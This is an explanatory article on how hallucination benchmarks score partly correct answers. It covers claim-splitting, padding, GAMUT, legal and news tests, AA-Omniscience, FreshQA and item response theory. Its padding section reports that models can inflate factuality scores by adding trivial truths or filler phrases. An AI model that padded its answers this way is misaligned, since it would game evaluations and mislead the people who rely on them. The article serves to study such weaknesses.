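However, the finest split does not always work best, according to *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022), which compared units ranging from whole documents to parts of sentences. The paper checked summaries against their sources using models that judge whether one text implies another. Extra context improved the results on some datasets but not on others. Context can help because a sentence such as "They stayed for three days" is impossible to check without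 knowing who stayed where.

These repairs make scores more consistent but do not change how claims are weighted. If every claim counts equally, and a splitter finds six claims in a sentence about someone's childhood but only one in the sentence about their cause of death, the childhood sentence counts six times as much toward the score.

### Padding with obvious truths

A model can also raise its score by adding claims that nobody would dispute. An answer with six true claims out of ten scores 60%, and adding ten trivial truths raises that to 80% even though the four errors remain. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score.

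F1@K only partly protects against padding, because each added true claim also raises recall until the answer has K true claims. A response-level rate is harder to inflate this way because adding trivial true claims doesn't remove the four errors.

*Core* proposes that graders count only claims that are informative and unique. Under this rule, the ten repetitions would count once at most, and probably not at all, because everyone with a biography is human. Someone must still decide what is informative, which depends on the reader. For example, stating a famous president's nationality tells most readers nothing new, but an obscure chemist's nationality may be the most useful fact in the text.

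Padding can raise a score even when it contains no facts about the subject. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), researchers padded summaries with phrases such as "the document discusses" or with a sentence asserting that the summary was faithful to its source. They found that these additions could inflate the scores from most of the automatic measures they tested. This weakness matters more if a developer also uses such a score as a reward in training.

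Tests that reward completeness have a similar problem with length. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. On the main version of the test, it subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. In the GPT-5.5 card, this moves GPT-5.1 from the highest of five scores (64.2) to the lowest (50.9), because its answers averaged 4,222 characters. A long answer full of useful detail loses as many points as an equally long padded one.

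### GAMUT: errors cost more than omissions

Chen and colleagues at Meta built a test called GAMUT that starts from what a complete answer should contain. Its 1,813 questions accompany photographs, most taken with smart glasses. For example, someone looking at a flaky pastry might ask what technique produces the layers and how they form in the oven. For each question, a language model researched the topic and drafted a list of checks, which people then revised. Each question has about 15 checks on average.

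A check can cover more than a single fact. If a question has many valid answers, such as dishes that use a certain ingredient, one check may require at least two of seven listed dishes, and further checks give a little extra credit for each additional dish. When order matters, as in the history of an invention, a separate check covers the sequence. Each check also belongs to one of three tiers: "answer-critical", "valuable" or "context".

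A language model then gives one of four verdicts on each check.

| Verdict | Meaning | Added to the numerator | Added to the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets | The answer contains what the check requires | 1 | 1 |
| Partially meets | Right but imprecise, such as the correct genus without the species | λ = 0.5 | 1 |
| Missing | The answer doesn't cover the point | 0 | 1 |
| Contradicts | The answer states something incompatible with the check | μ = −2 | 2 |

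If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, in the order of the table, the score for a tier is

s = (M + λP + μC) / (M + P + S + |μ|C)

Suppose an answer meets six of a tier's ten checks, partially meets two, misses one and contradicts one. Its score is (6 + 1 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 5/11, or about 0.45. If the model had left out the false statement, the check would have counted as missing and the score would have been 7/10. If it had got the point right, the score would have been 8/10. In this example, then, omitting the point lowers the score by 0.10 and getting it wrong lowers it by about 0.35. An answer that contradicts every check scores −1.

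The overall score weights the answer-critical tier at 0.6, the valuable tier at 0.3 and the context tier at 0.1. If the tier in the example were answer-critical, and the valuable and context tiers scored 0.50 and 0.40, the overall score would be 0.46 with the false statement and 0.61 without it.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first among 14 models with 58.7%. It met 55.2% of the checks, partially met 11.5%, missed 29.2% and contradicted 4.1%. Omissions were far more common than errors for every model, so the models differed mostly in how complete their answers were. The penalty for errors still seems to have affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (53.1% against 51.8%) even though it met fewer of the checks (45.3% against 52.1%), probably in large part because it contradicted fewer of them (2.6% against 5.9%).

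Scores rose by 7 to 22 points when the researchers named the subject in the question, so models no longer had to recognise it in the photograph. Even then, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 73.7%.

Every model received the verdict "partially meets" on 9% to 14% of the checks. Even a narrow check can lead to this verdict, because an answer can be right but not precise enough. Min and colleagues had hoped to avoid this category by splitting answers into small enough pieces.

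Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and the checks, which may have helped it rank first. Chen and colleagues re-graded all the answers with Claude Opus 4.8 and got the same ranking. This makes it unlikely that Gemini favoured itself as a grader, but Claude used the same checks, so any advantage Gemini gained from drafting them would remain.

GAMUT is also a poor measure of how much a model invents. Naming a dish that is not among the seven listed does not change the score, and the invented three-day stay on the Moon would lower it only if a check covered the length of the stay. Trivial truths do not raise the score either, because no check covers them. The test suits questions on which the reader wants a full picture and can tolerate a small error, such as how to look after a plant.

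### When one error is enough to fail

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is the legal test in which one material hallucination cancels all credit. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors unlikely to affect the legal interpretation don't change the score. The test consists of 120 tasks from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Three language models grade each document against a list of criteria and check it against the source documents for hallucinations. The score for a task is the share of the three graders who find that the document meets every criterion.

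A memo that covers 20 required points and gets one of them badly wrong has a claim-level precision of 95%. If all the points are in the same tier, GAMUT's formula gives it (19 − 2) / (19 + 2), or 81%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it scores 0, the same as a memo that is wrong throughout.

These measures can differ widely. In December 2026, the leading system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the individual criteria but scored only 20.8%. One of Harvey's sample tasks, a review of a fictional $458 million acquisition, has 57 criteria, according to an article on Xira. If a system met each criterion with an independent probability of 94.4%, it would meet all 57 less than 4% of the time. The actual score is much higher, which suggests that failures are concentrated in the harder tasks, although some tasks may also have fewer criteria.

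Systems with very different weaknesses can get almost the same score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 8.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 8.6%. Muse Spark met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other system in the top 15, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. GPT-6 Astra met only 90.6% of the criteria but averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task. A law firm would have to check Muse Spark's documents for invented content and GPT-6 Astra's for gaps.

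The strict rule makes sense when a single error can make the whole document useless and nobody will check every line before using it. Artificial Analysis also gave no partial credit in an earlier version of the test, and justified this by the high standard that legal work has to meet. If a lawyer reviews every draft anyway, a memo with one gap may still save hours of work, and its score of zero is misleading. The share of criteria met and the number of hallucinations per task are then more informative. Artificial Analysis publishes both, along with a "near-pass rate" that allows one or two missed criteria but still gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination.

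## How far does a reported hallucination rate move when the rule changes?

Changing how partly correct answers are scored can move a published score by a fraction of a point or by more than thirty points, and it can change which of two models looks more reliable. The size of the change depends on how many partly correct answers a model gives and on the formula that turns the grades into a rate.

### The formulas

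Suppose a model gets *n* questions. It answers *c* of them correctly, *p* partly correctly and *i* incorrectly, and abstains on the remaining *a*. Tests combine these counts in different ways:

- share of false answers, lenient rule = i / n
- share of false answers, strict rule = (i + p) / n
- AA-Omniscience hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = (c − i) / n

The first two rates differ by exactly p/n, so a model that gives few partly correct answers will have nearly the same rate under both rules. Partly correct answers lower the AA-Omniscience rate because they add to its denominator but not its numerator. In the net score, which Artificial Analysis multiplies by 100, they count as zero, as abstentions do.

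Two invented models each get 100 questions. Model A gives 50 correct, 5 partly correct and 35 incorrect answers, and abstains on 10. Model B gives 44 correct, 26 partly correct and 20 incorrect answers, and also abstains on 10.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false answers, lenient rule | 35% | 20% | B |
| Share of false answers, strict rule | 40% | 46% | A |
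| AA-Omniscience rate | 70% | 36% | B |
| Same rate, with partial answers as incorrect | 80% | 82% | A |
| Same rate, with partial answers as correct | 78% | 67% | B |
| Net score | 15 | 24 | B |
| Net score, with partial answers as incorrect | 10 | −2 | A |

On the AA-Omniscience rate, Model A looks about twice as bad as Model B. If partly correct answers count as incorrect, Model A looks slightly better than Model B. Nearly all of the change comes from Model B, which has 26 partly correct answers.

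Counting partly correct answers as correct also raises both AA-Omniscience rates, because it removes those answers from the denominator. Leaving them out gives the same result. Artificial Analysis's formula therefore produces the lowest rate of these treatments.

Two models swap places when the one with fewer incorrect answers has enough extra partly correct ones to cancel its advantage. If both got the same number of questions, the condition is

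p_B − p_A > i_A − i_B > 0

In the example, Model B has 15 fewer incorrect answers and 21 more partly correct ones, so the models' order reverses. The same condition applies to the AA-Omniscience rate if *p* and *i* are shares of each model's answers that were not correct. Model B's incorrect share is then 34.3 points lower than Model A's and its partly correct share is 36.4 points higher, so the order again reverses, though narrowly.

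Suppose a partly correct answer earns credit *w*, between 0 and 1, and counts as 1 − *w* of an error. When errors are measured as a share of all answers, the two models tie at a *w* of about 0.29. On the AA-Omniscience rate, they tie at about 0.06, so Model B looks better unless a partly correct answer counts as almost a full error.

The AA-Omniscience rate is also more sensitive to reclassification when a model is more accurate, because the denominator is smaller. If 5% of all answers are partly correct, counting them as incorrect adds 10 points to the rate of a model with 50% accuracy and 25 points to the rate of a model with 80% accuracy.

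### Questions about things that do not exist

Some researchers avoid partly true answers by asking about invented things, so any information the model gives about them is false. They must still decide whether to count a mild false claim as much as a bold one.

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, made up 200 names of bacterial species, in four sets of 50, and tested 57 models on them. Some names were pairs of English words that a biologist would recognise as fake, such as "Amber Field". Others sounded Latin, such as "Solispira lumina", and the rest combined a real genus with an invented species name or an invented genus with a real species name. Each model had to rate its knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or reply "NA" if it did not recognise the species.

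The paper counts every reply other than "NA" as a hallucination, which gives rates from 0.5% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 92% for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Score Calculation*, on the project's website, also reports rates that exclude "limited" replies, which it treats as partial hallucinations. These rates range from 0–0.5% for frontier systems to about 65% for the weakest models.

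A "limited" reply is the model's rating of its own knowledge. It is not partly correct in the usual sense, because there is nothing to know about a species that does not exist. Still, the results show how much a middle category can matter. Counting "limited" replies as hallucinations raises the highest rate in the table by about 27 points. The change at the top of the table is small in points but large in proportion. GPT-5 failed to reject 5 of the 200 names (2.5%). If it is one of the frontier systems on the website, it claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of at most one name, so leaving out "limited" replies would cut its rate by at least four-fifths.

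The website also offers a graded score, which Münch and colleagues explain there. A model earns three points for "NA", two for "limited", one for the middle level and none for "extensive", and its score is the average. A model that claimed limited knowledge of every invented species would score 2, as would one that rejected two-thirds of the names and claimed extensive knowledge of the rest. Their hallucination rates would be 100% and 33% under the paper's rule, or 0% and 33% if "limited" replies didn't count as hallucinations. The graded score avoids a sharp cut-off, but it doesn't distinguish frequent mild overclaiming from occasional bold invention.

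The wording of the prompt can affect the result as much as the scoring rule. Llama 3 8B failed on 98% of the names with the shortest of three prompts and on 74% with the longest, which describes each knowledge level in detail and allows "NA" as an answer.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a larger test, has no middle category and counts every response that doesn't abstain as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Of the six models run on the full set, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate (7.3%) and Gemma 3 12B the highest (73.3%). The models hallucinated on 33.4% of prompts that asked what a term meant, but on only 16.2% of those that asked whether it existed.

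This rule is easy to apply, and it suits tests of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. However, it scores a tentative guess at a term's meaning the same as a detailed invented history. The published rates don't separate the two, so a reader cannot work out how much of the gap between Llama and Gemma would remain under a milder rule.

### A right answer with a wrong detail

FreshQA is still useful because its designers scored the same answers under both a strict and a lenient rule. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) tested models on its 500 questions. Many concerned facts that change over time, and a quarter rested on a false premise, such as asking when the UK adopted the euro. Under the lenient rule, which they call "relaxed", only the main answer had to be right. Under the strict rule, an answer with any false or outdated detail received no credit.

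For example, one response correctly named Max Verstappen as the latest Formula 1 champion but falsely added that he had won the European Formula Three championship in 2014. It counted as right under the lenient rule and wrong under the strict one.

The table shows the accuracy of five systems under each rule. The middle column is the average of the other two, which is what each system would have scored if answers that passed only the lenient rule had earned half credit. Vu and colleagues developed FreshPrompt, a method for adding search results to the prompt.

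| System | Strict rule | Half credit | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 56.0% | 59.0% | 62.0% |
| Perplexity | 52.2% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| ChatGPT | 32.0% | 36.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4 | 28.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% |

Two pairs of systems change order between the strict and lenient rules. ChatGPT beats GPT-4 under the strict rule but loses under the lenient one. GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt does the same against Perplexity, and those two are practically tied with half credit. The gaps in these pairs are between 3 and 5 points, so chance may have contributed to the order on a test of 500 questions.

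GPT-4 lost 17.8 points under the strict rule and ChatGPT lost 9.4, but the larger fall doesn't show that GPT-4 made up more details. Vu and colleagues suggest the difference between a model's scores under the two rules as a measure of hallucination, yet they attribute most of the fall for both models to outdated answers and refusals. The strict rule also rejects some true answers. One response correctly gave the number of United Nations members as 193 "as of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021". It failed because it left open whether the figure was still current.

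Perplexity's lead under the lenient rule came from questions with false premises, where it scored 58.1% and GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt scored 41.1%. The two tied at 68.9% on questions with valid premises. Under the strict rule, Perplexity's lead on the false-premise questions almost disappeared (37.1% against 36.3%). Perplexity had therefore often spotted the false premise but added something inaccurate or outdated.

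The scoring rule also changed whether a prompting technique appeared to help. Vu and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 540B worked examples, either with only the answers or with the reasoning written out as well. The version with reasoning scored higher under the lenient rule (22.8% against 20.2%) but lower under the strict rule (15.4% against 20.0%). Longer responses gave the model more opportunities to include a false detail. Scores barely differed between the rules for models that gave short, direct answers. Flan-PaLM, for example, scored 23.4% under the strict rule and 23.6% under the lenient one.

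FreshQA's strict and lenient rules both penalize imprecise answers. When the reference answer was 25 books, "over 20 books and novellas" was wrong under either rule. The gap between the strict and lenient scores therefore doesn't measure how many answers were true but too vague.

### An answer that is less precise than the reference

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured the effect of accepting less precise answers. Their method, GRANOLA, used a language model to add coarser answers to 12,452 questions that each had a single reference answer. For the birthplace of the actor Fiona Lewis, the accepted answers are, from most to least precise, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

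Its accuracy measure gives full marks to any answer on the list. A second measure, informativeness, gives the *k*-th answer a score of exp(−λ(*k* − 1)), so credit shrinks with each step down the list. The tester chooses λ to set how quickly it shrinks. With λ = 0.7, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex about 0.5 and England about 0.25.

Accepting coarser answers made little difference when Google's PaLM 2-L answered in the usual way. It gave the original reference answer to 49.5% of the questions, and another 5.6% of its answers matched only a coarser one. Yona and colleagues explain that models tend to give specific answers even when they are unsure. In their example, ChatGPT gave three different dates of birth for the economist Mark Bils, all in the correct year, but never answered simply "1958".

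They then changed how the model chose its answer. The new method samples several responses and asks a language model what those responses have in common, so three conflicting dates in 1958 become "1958". With this method, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points instead of about 5. The effect of a scoring rule therefore depends on how the model answers, and a correction worked out for one model may be badly wrong for another.

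The scoring rule also determines whether the new method counts as an improvement. For the smaller PaLM 2-M, the method cut wrong answers from 50% to roughly 36% and raised coarse but correct answers from about 5% to about 20%. This is a large gain under a lenient rule. If coarse answers count as wrong, however, the share of false answers stays at around 55%, and the score doesn't reflect the benefit of answering "1958" instead of inventing a full date.

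### News answers with some issues or significant ones

The widest gap between two counts of the same answers comes from a study of news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the study with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 responses on accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, added editorial comment, and context. For each criterion, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

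At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the responses, and the figure was 81% with the "some issues" ratings included. More than a third of the responses therefore had only lesser issues, and a two-way label would have to group them all either with the responses that had significant issues or with those that had no issues.

The 45% and 81% figures both include faults other than false statements. Sourcing problems were the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of responses, for example when a link did not support the claim beside it. Significant accuracy issues affected 20%. The same set of answers thus yields 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on which faults count and how serious they have to be. The 45% became the headline figure, but the 20% measures how often an assistant gets facts badly wrong.

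The assistants also look more alike when any issue counts, not just significant ones. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. That put Gemini about 42 points above the average of the other three. When any issue counts, Gemini can be at most about 25 points above that average. The overall rate was 81%, so even if every Gemini response had an issue, the other three would average about 75%.

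The BBC had run a similar study on its own a few months earlier. Among responses to the BBC's questions, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the international one. Comparing these two figures is fairer than comparing 51% with the international figure of 45%, because the second study involved many more broadcasters.

### The current AA-Omniscience standings

In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Scores have risen sharply in a year, even though the current version leaves out the easiest questions. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, the best score was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero.

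A different model led on each of the three measures. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Since Argon was not among the top three on net score, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The results page gives these three measures but no separate count of partly correct answers. Any two of the measures are enough to calculate the shares of correct and incorrect answers. For Fable 5.1, subtracting the net score from accuracy (68 − 46) shows that about 22% of its answers were incorrect. The remaining 10% were partly correct answers and abstentions, in unknown proportions. The table shows the same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, with calculated values marked "about".

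| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

The two models are 8 points apart on net score and nearly 60 points apart on hallucination rate. Fable answers more questions correctly. When the models don't answer correctly, Fable usually gives a wrong answer, while Carbon usually abstains or gives a partial answer.

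The two rates also cover different questions, because each includes only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed a similar problem in comparing how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. One solution was to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and rankings often reversed. The equivalent for hallucination rates would be to use only the questions that neither Fable nor Carbon answered correctly, which would require results for each question.

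In the news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that the model hallucinated at 4.2% "on factual questions" and cites an update to the test on 7 November. The organisation's own page is the better source, and it gives 11%. Voss may have used the rate for Argon, which the page rounds to 4%, or a different denominator, since incorrect answers made up between 4% and 5% of all Carbon's answers. Either way, a reader who takes the 11% as a share of all questions will overestimate how often Carbon is wrong by a factor of more than two.

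Jackson and colleagues released some of the questions and the grader's instructions, so anyone with access to a model can run it on those questions and produce the missing counts of partial answers. The results would probably resemble those for the full test, since Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions across 86 models.

### Which rankings survive

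If one system beats another under both the strict and the lenient rule, it also wins with any partial credit in between, because each system's score changes linearly with the credit given. The published FreshQA scores for search systems and OpenAI's chat models cover nine systems: the five in the table, GPT-3.5, Google Search, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a search method called Self-Ask. Of the 36 possible pairs, 32 keep the same order under both rules.

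GPT-4 with FreshPrompt ranks first under both rules, and its strict score of 75.6% is higher than the lenient score of any of the other eight systems. The four pairs that swap order include the two from the table. In the other two, GPT-3.5 with Self-Ask scores higher than Google Search and plain GPT-4 under the strict rule but lower than both under the lenient rule. Its score is only 0.4 points lower under the strict rule than under the lenient one, compared with drops of 7.8 points for Google Search and 17.8 for GPT-4.

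In the test with invented species, gpt-5-nano's position is also secure. It failed to reject only one of 200 names, so reweighting the "limited" replies could put it at most half a percentage point behind another model. The order in the middle of the table is less certain, but Münch and colleagues have published the full database of replies, so anyone can recalculate the order.

For AA-Omniscience, the counts of partly correct answers are missing, which leaves some rankings uncertain, but the published figures limit what those counts could be. Gemini 4 Carbon would keep a lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.1 under the strict rule unless at least 24% of all its answers were partly correct. This is unlikely in a test whose questions ask for a single name, date or number. Carbon's lead on net score is less secure. Counting partly correct answers as incorrect would put it behind Fable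 if its share of such answers were more than about 8 percentage points higher than Fable's. Claude Opus 5.5 is 2 points ahead of Fable on net score, so a difference of just over 2 percentage points in their shares of partly correct answers could reverse second and third place.

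## What does item response theory say a binary score throws away?

On FreshQA, ChatGPT scored higher than GPT-4 under the strict rule and lower under the lenient one. We can't tell from the scores alone which rule measured the two models better. We can compare the rules using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. IRT treats each answer as evidence about the test-taker's ability, which can't be observed directly, and lets us calculate how much of that evidence remains after a grader puts the answer in a category.

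### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ (theta), and each item a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. Writing exp(x) for e to the power x, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the ability is one unit above the difficulty and to 88% if it is two units above. The scale has no natural zero, so testers usually put the average test-taker at 0 and use the standard deviation as the unit. *The Elements of Item Response Theory and its Framework* (Favia, Comins and Thorpe, 2012) uses this scale in a study of students' misconceptions about astronomy. In a factual test for language models, θ would stand for something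 like how many facts of the tested kind a model can produce when asked.

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally well. This is often untrue. Strong models may miss a badly worded question almost as often as weak ones do, so the answers to it reveal little. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination, *a*, for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

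A larger *a* makes the curve steeper, so the chance of success rises quickly as ability passes the item's difficulty. When *a* is near zero, people of every ability have about the same chance of success.

Both models assume that one ability accounts for all the answers. They also assume that, once we know a test-taker's ability, the answer to one item doesn't help us predict the answer to another.

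### How much one answer reveals

In IRT, information measures how precisely we can estimate ability from an item's score. For an item with two possible scores, it equals a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. With a = 1, information peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5 and falls to about 0.10 when P is 0.88, because the result is easier to predict.

Information adds up over the items of a test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items with information of 0.25 each give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. Halving that error takes four times as many items. When a scoring rule discards information, we can therefore express the loss as the number of extra questions needed to make up for it.

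The general formula sums (P′)²/P over any number of categories, where P is the probability that a response falls in a category and P′ is the rate at which that probability changes with ability. A category contributes most when its probability changes quickly relative to the probability itself.

### A model for three categories

*A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring* (Masters, 1982) extended the Rasch model to items with several ordered scores. Suppose a grader gives 0 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a partly correct one and 2 for a correct one. Under his partial-credit model, the share of 1s among answers scoring 0 or 1 follows a Rasch curve with difficulty δ₁, and the share of 2s among answers scoring 1 or 2 follows another Rasch curve with difficulty δ₂. These difficulties are called thresholds. Incorrect and partly correct answers are equally likely at an ability of δ₁, and partly correct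 and correct answers are equally likely at δ₂.

If a share follows a Rasch curve, the ratio between the two probabilities is exponential:

P(1) / P(0) = exp(θ − δ₁)

P(2) / P(1) = exp(θ − δ₂)

Multiplying the ratios gives P(2)/P(0) = exp(2θ − δ₁ − δ₂). The probabilities of scoring 0, 1 and 2 are therefore proportional to 1, exp(θ − δ₁) and exp(2θ − δ₁ − δ₂). Since they must add up to 1, each probability is its term divided by the sum of all three.

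Muraki (1992), in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model*, let the discrimination differ between items, as the two-parameter model does. For any number of categories, the formula becomes

P(X = k) ∝ exp( sum over j = 1 to k of a(θ − δⱼ) )

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the sum is zero for k = 0. Muraki tried both versions on the answers of 3,679 American eighth-graders to 16 mathematics items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national programme of school tests. The version with varying discrimination fitted significantly better. NAEP uses it for items that earn several points, according to the technical documentation page *The Generalized Partial Credit Model* of the National Center for Education Statistics.

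Each item also has its own thresholds because, according to *Partial Credit model* in the manual of the Rasch software Winsteps, an almost correct answer to one question may be closer to correct than an almost correct answer to another. Rounding 24.8 to 25 and naming one astronaut out of two may both earn a partial grade, but the first could be much easier for a model than the second.

### What the strict and lenient rules lose

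For an item with a = 1, δ₁ = −1 and δ₂ = 1, and a model of average ability (θ = 0), the three terms are 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and 1, which add up to 4.72. The model's answer therefore has a 21% chance of being incorrect, 58% of being partly correct and 21% of being correct.

In the partial-credit models, an item's information equals a² times the variance of its score, where a is the item's discrimination. Here the average score is 1, and 42.4% of answers score one point above or below it, so the variance is 0.424. With a = 1, the information is also 0.424.

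Under a strict rule, only correct answers count as successes, and they make up 21.2% of answers at θ = 0. That share grows at a rate of 0.212 per unit of ability, so the information is 0.212² / (0.212 × 0.788), or 0.269. The lenient rule gives the same figure because the item is symmetrical. Either binary rule throws away 37% of the information in a three-category score. A tester would need about 158 questions with binary scores to match the precision of 100 questions with three-category scores.

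The losses are very different for stronger and weaker models.

| Ability (θ) | Incorrect | Partly correct | Correct | Information, graded | Information, strict | Information, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0.233 | 0.039 | 0.220 |
| −1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.368 | 0.134 | 0.312 |
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.424 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 0.368 | 0.312 | 0.134 |
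| 2 | 1% | 27% | 72% | 0.233 | 0.220 | 0.039 |

At θ = 2, the strict rule loses about 5% of the information and the lenient rule about 83%. Matching the information from 100 graded questions would take about 106 questions under the strict rule and nearly 600 under the lenient one. At θ = −2, the losses are reversed, with the strict rule losing about 83% and the lenient rule about 5%.

*Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) explains the difference with a formula, in which merging categories destroys the variance of the scores inside the merged group. For a strong model, the lenient rule merges partly correct and correct answers, which are 99% of its answers. Nearly every answer passes, and a pass doesn't show whether the model gave the year or only the decade. The strict rule merges incorrect and partly correct answers, which are 28% of the total. Since 95% of that group are partly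 correct, a tester who sees "wrong" can guess that the answer was partly correct.

The better cut-off therefore depends on how strong the models are compared with the questions. A lenient rule suits weak models, because it helps show whether they know anything about the subject, and a strict rule suits strong ones. If the questions and the lenient rule stay the same as models improve, the test becomes less informative. No single cut-off works well for a leaderboard that ranks small models alongside the best ones. Even for one model, the strict rule may be better on easy questions and the lenient rule on hard ones.

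These losses are large partly because the example item produces so many partly correct answers. If a model instead gave 45% incorrect, 10% partly correct and 45% correct answers, which is closer to the shares in CRAG, either binary rule would lose only about 9% of the information. Designers of short-answer tests who word their questions tightly lose little information by scoring answers as right or wrong.

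### Samejima's graded response model

An older model starts from the two binary rules themselves. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, described the chance of reaching at least a given score:

P(at least partly correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b₁)))

P(fully correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b₂)))

The first line is the success rate under a lenient rule, and the second is the rate under a strict one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the chance of a partly correct answer. More answers pass the lenient rule than the strict one, so b₁ has to be lower than b₂.

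Masters's thresholds have no such restriction, because each is defined by only two neighbouring categories. The threshold values also have different meanings in the two models. With b₁ = −1, b₂ = 1 and a = 1, a language model at θ = 0 gives a partly correct answer 46% of the time in Samejima's model, compared with 58% in the partial-credit model with thresholds of −1 and 1.

Both models lead to nearly the same conclusion about binary scoring. For this item at θ = 0, Samejima's model gives information of 0.287 under graded scoring and 0.197 under either binary rule, a loss of 32%. At θ = 2, the strict rule loses about 1% and the lenient rule about 77%.

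Samejima also proved that splitting a category in two never lowers an item's information. The split adds information unless the probabilities of the two parts change at the same proportional rate as ability rises. If strong and weak models had the same ratio of partly correct to incorrect answers, for example, a tester could merge those two categories without losing information about ability. In Samejima's calculations for an imaginary six-item test, adding a third category increased the information more than adding a fourth.

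The proof assumes that the tester knows the items' discriminations and difficulties. In practice, the tester has to estimate them from the same data, and a category that graders rarely use provides little data for this. In *Collapsing or Not?*, Quan and Wang (2025) simulated tests with 150 to 2,000 test-takers and a category that received 5% or 2.5% of the answers. When the data followed Samejima's model, merging the rare category into a neighbour left the ability estimates almost unbiased and made them slightly more accurate.

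Merging categories caused more trouble when the data followed Muraki's partial-credit model. Samejima's model still holds after a merger, because removing a category only removes one of the curves. Partial-credit models do not, and *An Information Matrix Test for the Collapsing of Categories* (Harel and Steele, 2018) makes the same point about Masters's version. Quan and Wang found that these mergers biased the estimated discriminations and thresholds, and their test for poor fit detected the problem only in the larger samples. The estimates of test-takers' abilities were still about as accurate as before. A benchmark that has tested 86 language models has fewer test-takers than the smallest of these simulations, so its designers could easily miss the poor fit.

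### The gain in a real test

Samejima tried the graded response model on a reasoning test that 883 students aged about 13 to 15 took near Tokyo in 1960. In one item, students had to work out which digits a set of letters stood for. The whole puzzle was solved by 202 students, and another 187 found only the first two letters. A strict rule that credited only full solutions would have put those 187 with the 494 who found neither letter.

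We can use Samejima's published parameters to calculate how much information the middle category added. For a student of average ability, the item's information is about 0.80 with three scores and 0.46 under the strict rule, a loss of 42%. The lenient rule loses only about 12%, because the puzzle was hard for most students.

Using four categories added much less information for another item. It asked students to find the principle behind a classification of figures and apply it to 18 test figures. Samejima gave full marks for 18 correct figures and separate middle scores for 17 and 16. For an average student, the strict rule loses only about 13% of this item's information. The middle categories were close together in difficulty, and only 87 students fell into them, so the finer grades separated few students who differed much in ability.

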